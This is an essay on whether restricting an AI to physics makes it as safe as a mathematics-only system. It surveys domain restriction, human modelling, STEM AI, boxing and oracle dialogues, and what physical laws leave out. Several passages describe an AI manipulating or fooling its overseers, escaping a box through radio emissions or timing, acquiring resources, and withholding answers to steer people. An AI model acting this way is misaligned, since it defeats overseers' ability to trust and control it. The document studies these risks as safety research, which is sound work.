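# Is physics as safe a subject for AI as mathematics?

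## Why physics has been grouped with mathematics

Domain restriction is a proposed way of making a powerful AI system safer. Developers limit what the system learns from, or what anyone may ask it about, so that it lacks knowledge it would need to do harm. For example, nobody worries that a chess program will blackmail its owner, even if it can beat every living player, because it has no information about owners, money or secrets. People who favour domain restriction hope to keep some of that harmlessness in systems that do far more valuable work. They usually propose restricting these systems to mathematics, and often mention physics alongside it.

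A mathematics-only system learns from and works on only formal mathematics, so it has no data about the actual world. A physics-only system learns from physical laws, simulations or measurements and has no data about people. A general language model, like those behind today's chatbots, is neither, even when physicists use it, because its training data also includes novels, news and advice columns.

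A world model is a system's internal representation of its surroundings that lets it predict what will happen next, or what would follow from an action. A human model is a representation of how people think, choose or judge. A program that predicts where a thrown ball will land has a very small world model and no human model, while one that predicts which advertisement someone will click has a human model and may represent little else about the world.

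*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) set out an early and unusually concrete plan for domain restriction. Developers would first have a capable AI system write the smallest program that can still learn whatever it is taught. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written.) Making the program smaller would remove facts, since they take up space and can be taught later. Developers would then teach separate copies different subjects and control everything each copy is given, which Drexler called knowledge metering. They could also restore each copy to a saved state after every task, so that stray information from the tasks does not build up.

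The plan depends on there being facts that no learner, however intelligent, could guess. Drexler gives the example of vocabulary, since a brilliant learner with no samples of language could not know whether to produce a dictionary of Chinese or of Klingon. Some knowledge of chemistry is also impossible to guess because it depends on quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler thought that the knowledge the stripped-down learner would keep in any case belongs to the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic. He listed physics separately from these, with the natural sciences.

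Drexler still thought that physical engineering could be made fairly safe, and sketched a design system in two parts. The outer part talks and draws with users, and turns their wishes into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. The inner part generates designs, tests them in simulation and stores the good ones, without dealing with users. Drexler admitted two weaknesses. It can be extremely hard to judge how much a learner might infer from informal samples of knowledge about the world, and reasoning from ends to means forms a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning.

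### Ignorance of people as a safeguard

Later writers mostly judged a subject's safety by whether it involved people, which put physics in the same group as mathematics. The fullest argument is in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They urged caution about any design for a generally capable AI that relies on human models, including the many designs in which the AI learns human preferences in order to be safe.

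Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and the designs look good to the people who inspect them. If the system has no model of humans, there is no particular reason for its designs to look good unless they are good. If it does have one, it may have fitted its designs to the inspectors' taste, so their approval is weaker evidence that the designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a pupil who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the material.

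A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve every good design and one bad design in ten. About 91 per cent of the approved designs are then good (0.5 divided by 0.55). If the system learns what inspectors like, so that all its bad designs pass too, the share falls to 50 per cent. The designs are no worse than before, but inspectors now approve all of them, so approval no longer helps to identify the good ones.

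Leaving out the human model removes only part of the problem. Developers who reject a strange design will adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose faults escape notice. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this pressure weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than continually inside the system's own search.

Manipulation is the more familiar worry. An AI with a good psychological model of people can more easily hide its intentions, find gaps in security or talk a guard into opening a door. Kumar and Garrabrant put modelling humans "very close to human manipulation in design space", so that a modest programming error might turn one into the other. They also preferred that an AI know little about people if its goals turned out badly wrong. An AI that pursues abstract puzzles without limit is a bad result, but one that accurately models human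 values and works against them because of a sign error could be much worse. They gave less weight to a further concern, that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged difficulties. Even an abstract task carries some information about whoever set it, which they called the problem of implicit human models. A collection of puzzles reveals something about the puzzle-makers, and physics texts carry similar traces of the people who wrote them. They also questioned how useful such tasks would be, asking how anyone would get to a better future from the solution to a well-specified, "human-independent" task, "like theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing".

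The pairing of atomically precise manufacturing with theorem proving is the clearest case of physics and mathematics being grouped together. Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects with control over where each atom goes, and a system that had mastered it would know a great deal about matter. But neither task is about people, which is enough reason to group them if the danger comes from AI systems modelling humans. The audit argument, however, fits theorem proving better than manufacturing. A proof checker, a program that mechanically confirms whether each step of a formal proof is valid, can audit a theorem prover without relying on anyone's taste, but fully auditing a new manufacturing process eventually requires running it.

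### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on "abstract science, engineering, and/or mathematics problems" and use transparency tools, which read a network's internal workings, to check that the model thinks about nothing else. Because of the "and/or", a mathematics-only system and a physics-only system are two versions of the same proposal. In both cases, the expected benefit is that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick its overseers.

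Hubinger did not think the choice of subject would make the model safe by itself. He judged that the best possible STEM problem-solver, in the limit of training, would probably be malign. It would have convergent instrumental goals, which are aims such as gathering resources that help with almost any task, and these would put it at odds with people. The hope was to stop the model from reaching that point by confining its reasoning to the STEM sandbox. But a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still create other models, and those might consider what lies outside. Hubinger thought developers could respond either by preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal or by making sure that any such search considers only the answer the model is producing. He thought ignorance of people might make either condition easier to enforce, since a model that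 represents agents is more likely to become one.

Some researchers favour a related proposal, a pure world model that only predicts. Hubinger doubted that prediction can be separated neatly from search, because a world model that can identify the best action for a given agent in a given situation must already be running some kind of search over actions. Physics naturally raises questions about which action is best, because engineers want to know which design or sequence of steps will work. A theorem prover also searches, but over proofs.

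Hubinger also worried about what would happen if STEM AI succeeded. Advances in protein folding and nanotechnology could bring enormous economic gains and cures for major illnesses, so STEM AI might be worth having for its own sake. But it could not help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because its safety comes from never modelling people. New technology would then make advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned, which Hubinger described with a borrowed term, a "vulnerable world". He suggested steering the system towards applications that might help with alignment, such as emulating a whole human brain in software, but was unsure whether that would work.

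### How much of a person is in a physics problem

Garrabrant's reasons had shifted by February 2021, when he debated the matter with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Rob Bensinger published their conversation as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021). Garrabrant now cared most about whether overseers can tell one kind of thinking from another. He thought twenty years of hard work might let them distinguish a model having superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of their telling whether a model was thinking about humans to help them or to manipulate them. The practical rule would therefore be to forbid all thinking about people, and physics is attractive because much of it might still be possible under that rule.

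Shah replied that the amount of human modelling an AI system does varies, and depends mostly on its task. He agreed that it is worth pushing AI systems towards work that needs little of it, "e.g. physics and engineering", and away from sales and marketing. If trainers judge only a system's results, those results can be fairly independent of human psychology, but judging its reasoning too lets in information about the trainers. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. In a marketing system it might add one per cent, because the system would already have so much.

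This endorsement is weaker than it may look. Shah expected that a system could learn general scientific reasoning from humans far more easily than it could discover it from scratch, and he would not have put resources into the approach himself. He also thought the approach would become unsafe as systems grew more capable. A somewhat superhuman physics system probably could not deceive its overseers, because it would have no idea what they are like. A vastly superhuman one with goals of its own would have a reason to want resources and therefore to study the outside world, where it might quickly learn about people. Garrabrant largely accepted this and said he did not want anyone to rely on such systems forever.

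One contributor to an AI safety forum went further, calling human technology a reasonably safe area, much as the board game Go is safe at any level of skill, and hoped that researchers could test alignment methods there without danger. Go programs have become superhuman by playing against themselves, with no data about anything beyond the board. Another contributor had proposed a test for whether training data is similarly free of information about our world: the data should be just as likely in an alternate universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms obeyed the outdated Bohr model. Data from self-play in Go passes this test. The same contributor considered inputs from Newtonian physics potentially riskier but more useful for engineering.

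Technology as people ordinarily understand it fails that test badly. In reply to the comparison with Go, a sceptic gave the example of designing faster computer processors. The system would need detailed information about how present factories work, which tools are available and how the software that runs on the chips is written. It would also need a description, ideally a discussion, of what the customer wants. Perhaps a few narrow optimisation problems within this task could be posed in a form that would be identical under other laws of physics. The sceptic's point seems right, and it also applies to much of physics itself. A system that has learned the measured mass of the electron has information about which universe it is in, unlike Drexler's stripped-down learner.

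### The mathematics-only comparison

A dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, shows what a stricter restriction would look like. In it, Alice proposes building an AI that only answers questions. Bob finds a fault, Alice adds a restriction, and they repeat this until Bob can find no more faults.

Alice first puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that electrons moving through the machine's transistors also give off radio waves, which the machine might learn to control. Alice then runs it inside three layers of simulation and withholds all information about its hardware. Bob says it can manipulate the person reading the answers. Alice decides not to tell it about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. Alice limits the answer to a few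 bits, then sends it at a fixed time after Bob notes that the timing can also carry a message.

At this stage the machine can output only a few bits, and Bob asks what use they could be. Alice would ask it which of two policies would better get the world through the arrival of advanced AI. Bob objects that nobody could trust the answer. If the machine's goals are wrong, its choice might lead to a future AI hostile to people, and no one could tell that from the answer.

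Alice's final version is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, the machine produces a proof, and a verifier checks it and outputs 0 or 1. Thermite then destroys the verifier, and no human reads the proof. Bob agrees that this might work but complains that it is useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says that even if some fields of mathematics advanced by decades, his own field of AI alignment would advance by perhaps a month, because its researchers spend their time working out which theorems they want and seldom get stuck on proving them. When Alice offers to let the machine suggest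 theorems, Bob worries again, because a machine that can propose ideas for building AI has many ways to influence how people build it.

The oracle is safe more because of how proofs work than because its subject is mathematics. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why, so the verifier can discard everything about the machine except the one bit that people asked for. The question about policies was just as short but had no such verifier. Physics has no exact equivalent either. A simulation can check a design against the laws written into it, but testing whether those laws and that design match the world requires an experiment. The experiment lets the machine's answer affect the world before anyone knows whether the answer was sound.

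Alice's example is no longer hypothetical. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof checkers. No paper explaining the argument accompanied the code, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The checking worked much as Alice imagined, but hardly any of her other restrictions applied. Alpöge guided the search, Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and anyone may now study the code. This does not affect Bob's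 complaint about usefulness, which never depended on whether a machine could find the proof.

Claude is also a general language model, and the most practical objection to domain restriction is that hardly anyone is building the systems the proposals describe. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers chose human data anyway. *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) gave up on such techniques for reasons unrelated to their technical merits. It described an earlier hope that developers would keep powerful systems off the internet, and ideally keep papers on machine learning and AI alignment out of their training data. By then, Microsoft's search engine Bing already had a leading language model with direct internet access. A reader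 of the Garrabrant and Shah transcript asked why a company would choose a restricted method over whatever gives the best results most cheaply. Shah answered that both speakers knew about those incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were.

A language model trained on the internet therefore still has a model of humans, even when it is asked only about physics. This objection is weaker for specialised systems. Shah's example of scientific work that needs no model of humans was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which shows that narrow systems can be very useful. But Shah said he would probably bet against a restricted system being able to do good scientific reasoning in general.

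### Four meanings of "safe"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for several properties, which a system can have separately.

A system with no model of people may be safe because it cannot work out what would fool an overseer, at least until it learns something about overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted a system with no such model, and Hubinger gave the lack of one as the reason for STEM AI.

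An AI that works on physics may be safe because it has no model of itself. Alice withheld all information about the hardware to achieve this. A system might represent computers, electric currents and radio waves in great detail and still lack self-location, the knowledge of which part of the described world it is. Without that knowledge, it has no way to single out its own machine to protect or exploit.

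The system may be safe because it has no means of acting on the world. The lunar chamber, the fixed timing and the single bit of output all restrict its connections rather than its subject, so they would protect people equally well from a system that knew history or psychology. The subject can still affect how likely the system is to find a connection its builders overlooked.

A subject may also be safe because nobody can put its answers to harmful use. Keeping the AI ignorant or confined does not prevent such use, since the person who reads the answer has their own knowledge and motives and can act in the world. Answers about atomically precise manufacturing could clearly be misused. This problem arises less often in mathematics, though much of modern encryption relies on number theory.

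## What physical laws say about the world, and what they leave out

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition of a world model and noted that people use the name for planning systems, video generators and language models. Whether a physics-only system has a world model therefore depends partly on the definition. But most definitions combine the same few parts, and physical laws contain only some of them.

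### A rule for how things change

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest definitions of a world model. The surroundings can be in any of a set of states, and an agent can take any of a set of actions. A transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s will turn into state s′ if the agent takes action a. A world model is any approximation of this function with a limited error.

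For a heated room, the states could be temperatures and the actions turning the heater on or off. One entry in the model might be a 90 per cent chance that a room at 18 degrees will reach 19 within ten minutes if the heater is on. Even a complete set of such entries does not include the room's current temperature.

Some other definitions require more. *From Tokens to States* (2026) adds probabilities for the starting state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, says a world model should let an agent infer the current state of the world as well as make predictions. Because sensors pick up only part of the world, this inference also requires an observation model, a rule for how hidden states produce sensor readings. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) looked only for a representation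 of the state, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a simplified floor plan, and left the effects of actions to later work.

Physical laws fit the definition that Richens and colleagues used. In Newtonian mechanics, a state is a list of positions and velocities. The law of gravitation gives each body's acceleration, which determines the state a moment later. A system that has learned this rule can apply it to any arrangement of bodies, but researchers have had to use simulated orbits to test whether networks learn it. The laws include neither the current state, which the definitions used by the Shanghai team and by Li and colleagues require, nor a list of actions. A robot arm's movement is a physical event just like a rock's fall, so the system would need some other way to know which events it controls.

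The formal definition of a world model is also easy to satisfy. *From Tokens to States* applies it to every language model by treating the text so far as the state and the next word fragment as the action. A theorem prover fits in the same way, with partial proofs as states and inference steps as actions. In this sense a mathematics-only system has a world model, but the world it models consists of proofs. A physics-only system differs because its transition rule holds for the world people live in.

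### Laws and initial conditions

The physicist Eugene Wigner held that the laws of nature cover only a small part of what people know about the inanimate world. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), he described them all as conditional statements that predict the world's later condition from its present one. Classical mechanics, for example, gives the accelerations of bodies if their positions are already known. It gives no information about whether the bodies exist, where they are or how fast they are moving. Wigner wrote that the laws are "entirely silent" on the existence of the Earth and the Sun.

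Wigner returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963). In a passage included in the collection *Eugene P Wigner* (2019), he compared physical laws to legal ones, which regulate behaviour under certain conditions but are not meant to regulate all of it. Physicists use the term "initial conditions" for the particular facts that a law starts from.

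Hartle (2002), in *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*, asked how much people would know about the world if they had a theory of everything, and answered "Not all that much". Predicting the path of a tennis ball requires its starting position, direction and speed as well as Newton's laws. A cat, a cannonball and an economics textbook all fall with the same acceleration, but someone who knows this still knows very little about cats or economics. Hartle estimated that the fundamental laws would fit in 10 or 20 megabytes, even with the ten or so textbooks students read to understand them. A fairly coarse description of the visible universe at a single moment would fill about 10⁸¹ compact discs, and there is not enough matter in all its planets, stars and galaxies to make them.

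Wigner pointed out an exception for machines such as radars and nuclear reactors. Physicists know all the relevant conditions in these machines because they set them, so the laws can predict what the machines will do. A physics-only system might contain no information about where the Earth is or who lives there, but with a blueprint and enough computing power it could predict how a reactor would behave. Leaving out information about the current state of the world therefore gives little protection when someone asks the system to design a device.

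The line between laws and initial conditions is not perfectly sharp. *Classic texts* (Brading and Castellani, 2003) reprints a passage in which Wigner called the division one of the most fruitful abstractions people have made, but thought it probably has limits. The electron's mass is a borderline case. Physicists usually treat it as part of the laws, but if there are many universes with different electron masses, it is a fact about which universe we are in.

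### Why a theory also has to locate the observer

The computer scientist Hutter (2009) argued in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a perfect description of the universe can still be useless for prediction. Suppose a program writes the whole numbers in binary one after another without end, as 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Every finite string of ones and zeros appears somewhere in this sequence, including one that records the entire history of the universe (if a finite record is possible). The program is tiny, so it could pass for a very elegant theory of everything. But it does not help anyone predict tomorrow's weather, because specifying where the right passage is takes about as many digits as writing it out.

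Hutter concluded that a complete theory needs initial conditions, a rule for how the state changes, and the location of the observer. It may also need to specify random noise and what the observer can perceive. To compare theories that fit the observations equally well, he added up the lengths of these parts in bits and preferred the smallest total. This eliminates the sequence of whole numbers as a theory, because its program is very short but specifying the observer's location in it takes a huge number of bits.

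In a more ordinary theory, specifying the location takes very few bits. Hutter needed about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from the eight planets and 33 to pick out one living person.

### The sizes of the missing parts

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, and each decimal digit of a number takes about 3.32 bits. The table applies this measure to several kinds of physical knowledge.

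| Fact | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 26 physical constants, to ten digits each | 260 × 3.32 | about 860 |
| One star among 10²² | 22 × 3.32 | about 73 |
| One planet among eight | log₂ 8 | 3 |
| One person among 8 billion | log₂ (8 × 10⁹) | about 33 |
| Exact state of a litre of air | 2.5 × 10²² molecules × 34 | about 10²⁴ |
| Positions of 10²² stars | 10²² × 30 digits × 3.32 | about 10²⁴ |

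Some of these inputs are rough. Hutter counted about 20 constants in the standard model, the current theory of particles, but including the masses and mixing of neutrinos brings the count to about 26. He allowed ten digits for each constant, though physicists know most of them much less precisely. *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (Tegmark, 1996) gave 10¹¹ stars in our galaxy and at least as many galaxies. Hutter tripled the resulting number of stars to include earlier generations, which adds less than two bits.

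A litre of air at room temperature and normal pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The measured entropy of air implies that describing its exact state, in as much detail as quantum mechanics allows, takes about 34 bits per molecule. The total is about 8.5 × 10²³ bits, which would fill roughly a hundred billion one-terabyte drives. This is about 10²¹ times as much information as it takes to describe all the constants of physics.

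The figures for location look alarmingly small by comparison. Specifying the star, the planet and the person takes 109 bits in total, about as much as 14 characters of text. It might seem that developers who hoped to hide someone's identity from a physics-only system would have to keep an implausibly small amount of information secret.

But those 109 bits are like a street address, which is useless without a map. A map of the stars would need three coordinates for each star. At ten digits per coordinate, that comes to about 10²⁴ bits, as much as the litre of air. A list of 8 billion people's names would be far smaller, at perhaps 160 gigabytes, but a physics-only system would lack that kind of data. Hutter's figures leave out these lists because his complete theory already contains a program that generates the whole universe, including the stars and people. No real system could run that program,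 so it would have to get the lists from data. Developers can realistically withhold the lists, but if a system already had them, developers could hardly hope to keep the 109 bits from it.

A physics-only system could still learn a great deal about the current state of the world, depending on what its developers count as physics. Measurements of particle collisions reveal almost nothing about the world beyond its laws, but astronomical tables give the layout of the solar system, and weather records describe the Earth in detail. Simulations with random starting conditions describe only imaginary states.

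### Could the state follow from the laws?

Tegmark's main argument is that the universe as a whole might take almost no information to describe, which at first seems to make the missing state unimportant. The universe may have begun in a very simple condition. Quantum mechanics does not allow the density of matter to have had exactly one value at each point, so the early universe was in a superposition, a combination of many slightly different states. Gravity then amplified the differences. The universe today would be a superposition of very different arrangements, with the Earth in one place in some and a metre further north in others.

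People do not notice the superposition because of decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings leaves each observer with a single definite arrangement. A short program could still describe the whole superposition, since it follows from the laws and a simple starting state. Describing just one arrangement would take an enormous amount of information, much as a list of lottery results is longer than a rule for generating every ten-digit number.

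This argument assumes that the universe started in a simple state and that superpositions never collapse into a single outcome. Tegmark accepted that the argument fails if they do collapse, because each random outcome then adds information. A reply, *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, questioned whether physics deals with the information in the whole superposition or only with what observers perceive in their own part of it.

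To predict its surroundings, a system would need the information that observers perceive. Tegmark imagined a physicist, Angélica, who measures many atoms and writes 0 or 1 for each. The superposition remains simple because it contains every possible list of results. But each version of Angélica has one particular list, and identifying it takes one bit for every atom. The descriptions of Tegmark's universe and Hutter's sequence of whole numbers are both short because they leave out the observer's location.

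Hartle similarly argued that a complete quantum theory would give a probability for every event, but that most of those probabilities would be close to 50 per cent, including the chance that the London stock market rises tomorrow. He attributed most of the regular behaviour of cats to four billion years of "frozen accidents", the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's term for chance events with lasting consequences. The same applies to human psychology and economics. If Hartle is right, even an unlimited intelligence could not derive the human race from physical laws alone, although it might learn a lot from observations.

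### How mathematics differs

Mathematics does not include the laws of the actual world. Mathematicians can study a force of gravity that weakens with the square of distance, as Newton's does, or one that weakens with the cube. A planet can keep to a stable orbit under the square law, but under the cube law a slight nudge can send a planet in a circular orbit spiralling into its star or away from it. A mathematics-only system could prove both results but could not find out which kind of gravity exists.

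Wigner noted that physicists use only a fraction of all mathematical concepts, so an unusually large number of theorems about one equation might hint that it matters to people. But that hint would not reveal the values of the physical constants. At ten digits each, 26 constants have about 2⁸⁶⁰ possible combinations, far too many for a system to guess the right one.

However, it is easy to give a system the missing information. Hutter estimated that a program for the known laws would take around ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Anyone who can set problems for a mathematics-only system can therefore include the basic laws of the universe in a problem.

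### Physics posed as a theorem

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposed getting useful answers from a powerful AI system that nobody trusts by releasing only what a verifier has confirmed, as with Alice's oracle in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The newer proposal used interactive proofs, in which the verifier exchanges many messages with the AI and chooses some of its questions at random. Such a verifier can check much harder claims than one that reads a fixed proof. In principle, these include answers to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution would take.

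One commenter thought the system could only confirm that a design exists, which would not help anyone build it. The author replied that people could extract the whole design through repeated questions. They would find the shortest length by asking whether a valid design exists below a given length, then ask whether a design of that length begins with 0, and continue until they had every digit. A million-bit design would take about a million answers. The AI could not steer people towards a design it preferred, because each question has only one correct answer. But it could influence what people ask next by refusing to answer some questions, which the author considered a potentially fatal problem.

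One possible use was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. The author reasoned that because physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws, it might be possible to specify molecular manufacturing devices mathematically and ask the system for designs that meet the specification. The author marked this idea "unclear if possible" and did not claim to know how hard the specification would be to write.

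A problem about designing a device might include the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum systems change, along with the masses and charges of the particles and a description of what the device must do. An AI system given this problem is no longer mathematics-only, even if its training was purely formal, because the user has supplied data about the actual world. Developers who want to keep a system mathematics-only therefore have to control the questions it receives as well as its training.

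The system could still solve the problem without knowing that the equation describes anything real, because a problem with a false electron mass would look much the same. Developers could also mix in copies of the problem with false constants to make the real one harder to identify. None of this would make the finished design safer, because the design would work in the real world whether or not the system knew that world existed.

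### Traces of people and the Earth in physics texts

Along with physical laws, an ordinary physics textbook contains a lot of the implicit information about people that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about.

The most familiar example is 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of a falling object near the Earth's surface. It depends on the Earth's mass and radius, though students often learn it like a law. From this figure and Newton's gravitational constant, a system can work out the planet's mass divided by the square of its radius, but not the mass or radius separately. Dividing standard atmospheric pressure, 101,325 pascals, by the same acceleration shows that about ten tonnes of air sit above each square metre of the surface. Textbooks also single out light with wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres as visible, which reveals what their readers' eyes can detect. The second, too, was originally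 defined as a fraction of the Earth's day.

The choice of problems is also informative, since exercises about bridges, lifts and semiconductors show what people build. To illustrate how little the laws depend on circumstances, Wigner remarked that two rocks fall in the same way whether or not it rains, whether they fall in a room or from the Leaning Tower, and whether a man or a woman drops them. An AI that read this passage could learn that there are men and women, that people build towers and that it rains where they live. Hartle's lecture on the limits of physical law mentions cats, a stock market index and the BBC news.

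Developers could remove many of these traces by replacing metres and seconds with ratios between physical quantities, and by generating practice problems at random. A system trained on simulations with random starting conditions would avoid most of them. Training on textbooks and research papers would expose a system to them, and that system would only loosely fit the definition of physics-only.

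Some of these traces matter more than others. Knowing the strength of gravity on the authors' planet would hardly help a system deceive them, but it supplies part of the state that the laws leave out. It could also help a system work out where it is, a risk that grows if the texts describe computers like its own. Worked solutions and explanations come closer to providing a model of humans, because they show what readers find difficult and what convinces them.

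### Descriptions without preferences

Another argument for the safety of physics is that its laws have no aims. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that physical laws predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whether the person sleeping below is good or bad. The researchers, who work at the research organisation LawZero, want to build an AI that is similarly indifferent and understands the world without wanting to change it.

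Their system would model everything from the motion of particles to the behaviour of people and other AI systems, so it would have the models of people that a physics-only system lacks. They hope to make it safe by limiting the actions available to it and training it in a way that gives it no goals, rather than by restricting its subject. Its training must not reward predictions for their effects on the world, because it might then learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

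The argument shows that accurate knowledge does not have to come with preferences. But a system that learns a physical law can still have preferences, even though the law has none. An engineer who wants to destroy a bridge uses the same mechanics as one who wants to keep it standing. Fornasiere and colleagues conceded that developers can easily give a predictive language model goals through further training or the software around it. They also accepted that their own system could be misused, and wanted to restrict access to it.

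Richens and colleagues described planning as combining a world model with a goal to decide what to do. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned an accurate transition function, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. For example, their formula implies that if an agent does as well as possible on every goal with up to 51 steps, an observer could use its choices to estimate the probability of any fifty-fifty event in its surroundings to within 0.1. An agent therefore needs the kind of knowledge that physical laws provide to pursue goals competently, even though those laws don't imply that any goal is better than another.

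Theorems contain no preferences either, so this argument applies equally to mathematics and cannot show that physics is as safe. The difference between the two subjects matters once a system has an aim, such as moving a particular object. A system with only mathematical knowledge can work out what would happen under any laws it considers, but it cannot tell which laws apply. A physics-only system has the actual laws, but to make a plan it still has to find out where the object is and which movements it can control.

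## How much can be worked out from the laws or from a few observations

A physics-only system could try to fill the gaps in its knowledge in two ways. It could start from the laws of physics and calculate what they imply about chemistry, living things and people. Or it could start from a few observations and work out what kind of world must have produced them. If either method worked well enough, developers could not keep the system ignorant of people just by leaving them out of its data.

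### From the laws to chemistry

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were completely known. The only difficulty, he said, was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". *From digital hype to analogue reality* illustrates the scale of this problem with the example of a chemist mixing two substances in a laboratory, who typically combines about 10²⁴ molecules.

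In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Laughlin and Pines wrote out the equation that governs everyday matter, including air, rocks, fire and people. It needs only a few measured quantities, such as the mass and charge of the electron. But nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, and they argued that no computer ever will.

Recording whether each of 300 coins shows heads or tails takes 300 entries. Describing 300 quantum particles that each have two possible states takes far more, because the particles can be in a superposition, and a full description then needs a separate number for every combination of states. Two particles have four combinations, three have eight, and 300 have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Each added particle doubles the memory a computer needs. The visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a computer that stored one number on each atom would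 need the atoms of about 20 billion such universes to describe 300 particles.

Electrons have many more possible combinations than coins because each electron can be anywhere in space. A computational physicist who writes about AI gave the example of table salt, which has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. Even a crude grid with ten points along each dimension gives each electron 1,000 positions, so the 28 together have 10⁸⁴ combinations.

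A quantum computer avoids the memory problem because it can store the state of 300 particles in 300 of its own two-state parts. But theorists expect some tasks, such as finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary material, to remain hard even for these machines.

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that the obstacle is more than a shortage of computing power. He ordered the sciences from particle physics through chemistry and biology to psychology and the social sciences, and thought that each one requires new concepts and as much creativity as the one before.

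Anderson used ammonia as one of his examples. Chemists picture its molecule as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. But the nitrogen passes through the triangle to the other side about 30 billion times a second. In the exact quantum description, any state that stays the same over time is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverted form. Shape does not appear in the equation, though it is an extremely useful concept in chemistry. Anderson challenged readers to predict the molecule's behaviour from the laws without first thinking of the pyramid. Heavier molecules invert more slowly, and sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do, so chemists can treat their shapes as fixed.

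Anderson also pointed out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, 30 years before they explained it. And they already knew the effect existed, because an experiment had revealed it in 1911. An AI system with only the laws would first have to suspect that such an effect exists.

Laughlin and Pines went further and claimed that anyone "locked in a room" with a full description of a material's energy could not discover the rules of its large-scale behaviour without experiments. This seems too strong if it covers every possible intelligence. Their examples, like Anderson's, show what human physicists have found difficult, and a faster or more imaginative reasoner might have needed much less than 30 years. The need for 2³⁰⁰ numbers is a firmer limit, but it applies only to an exact description.

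### How far approximations go

Physicists rarely insist on exact calculations. Laughlin and Pines themselves credited approximate ones with explaining the sizes of atoms, the strength of chemical bonds and why some materials are transparent. But they considered such methods an art that depends on experiments and is least reliable where experimental information is scarce.

The most popular method is density functional theory, which won Walter Kohn a Nobel Prize in 1998. According to *Density Functionals of Chemical Bonding*, Kohn said in his Nobel lecture that the full quantum description of a system's electrons stops being a legitimate scientific concept at around 1,000 electrons. His theory uses only the density of electrons at each point in space. For the salt example, this replaces 10⁸⁴ numbers with 1,000. But nobody knows the exact formula for how the electrons' interactions depend on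 their density, so physicists approximate it.

The computational physicist illustrated the result with the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. A simple version of density functional theory might take one minute on a supercomputer for 100 electrons and two years for 10,000, but it often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A more accurate method, GW, would take about 100 minutes for 100 electrons and 19,000 years for 10,000. Even its best version is off by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. The physicist concluded that no available method could guarantee an error below 1 per cent for every material.

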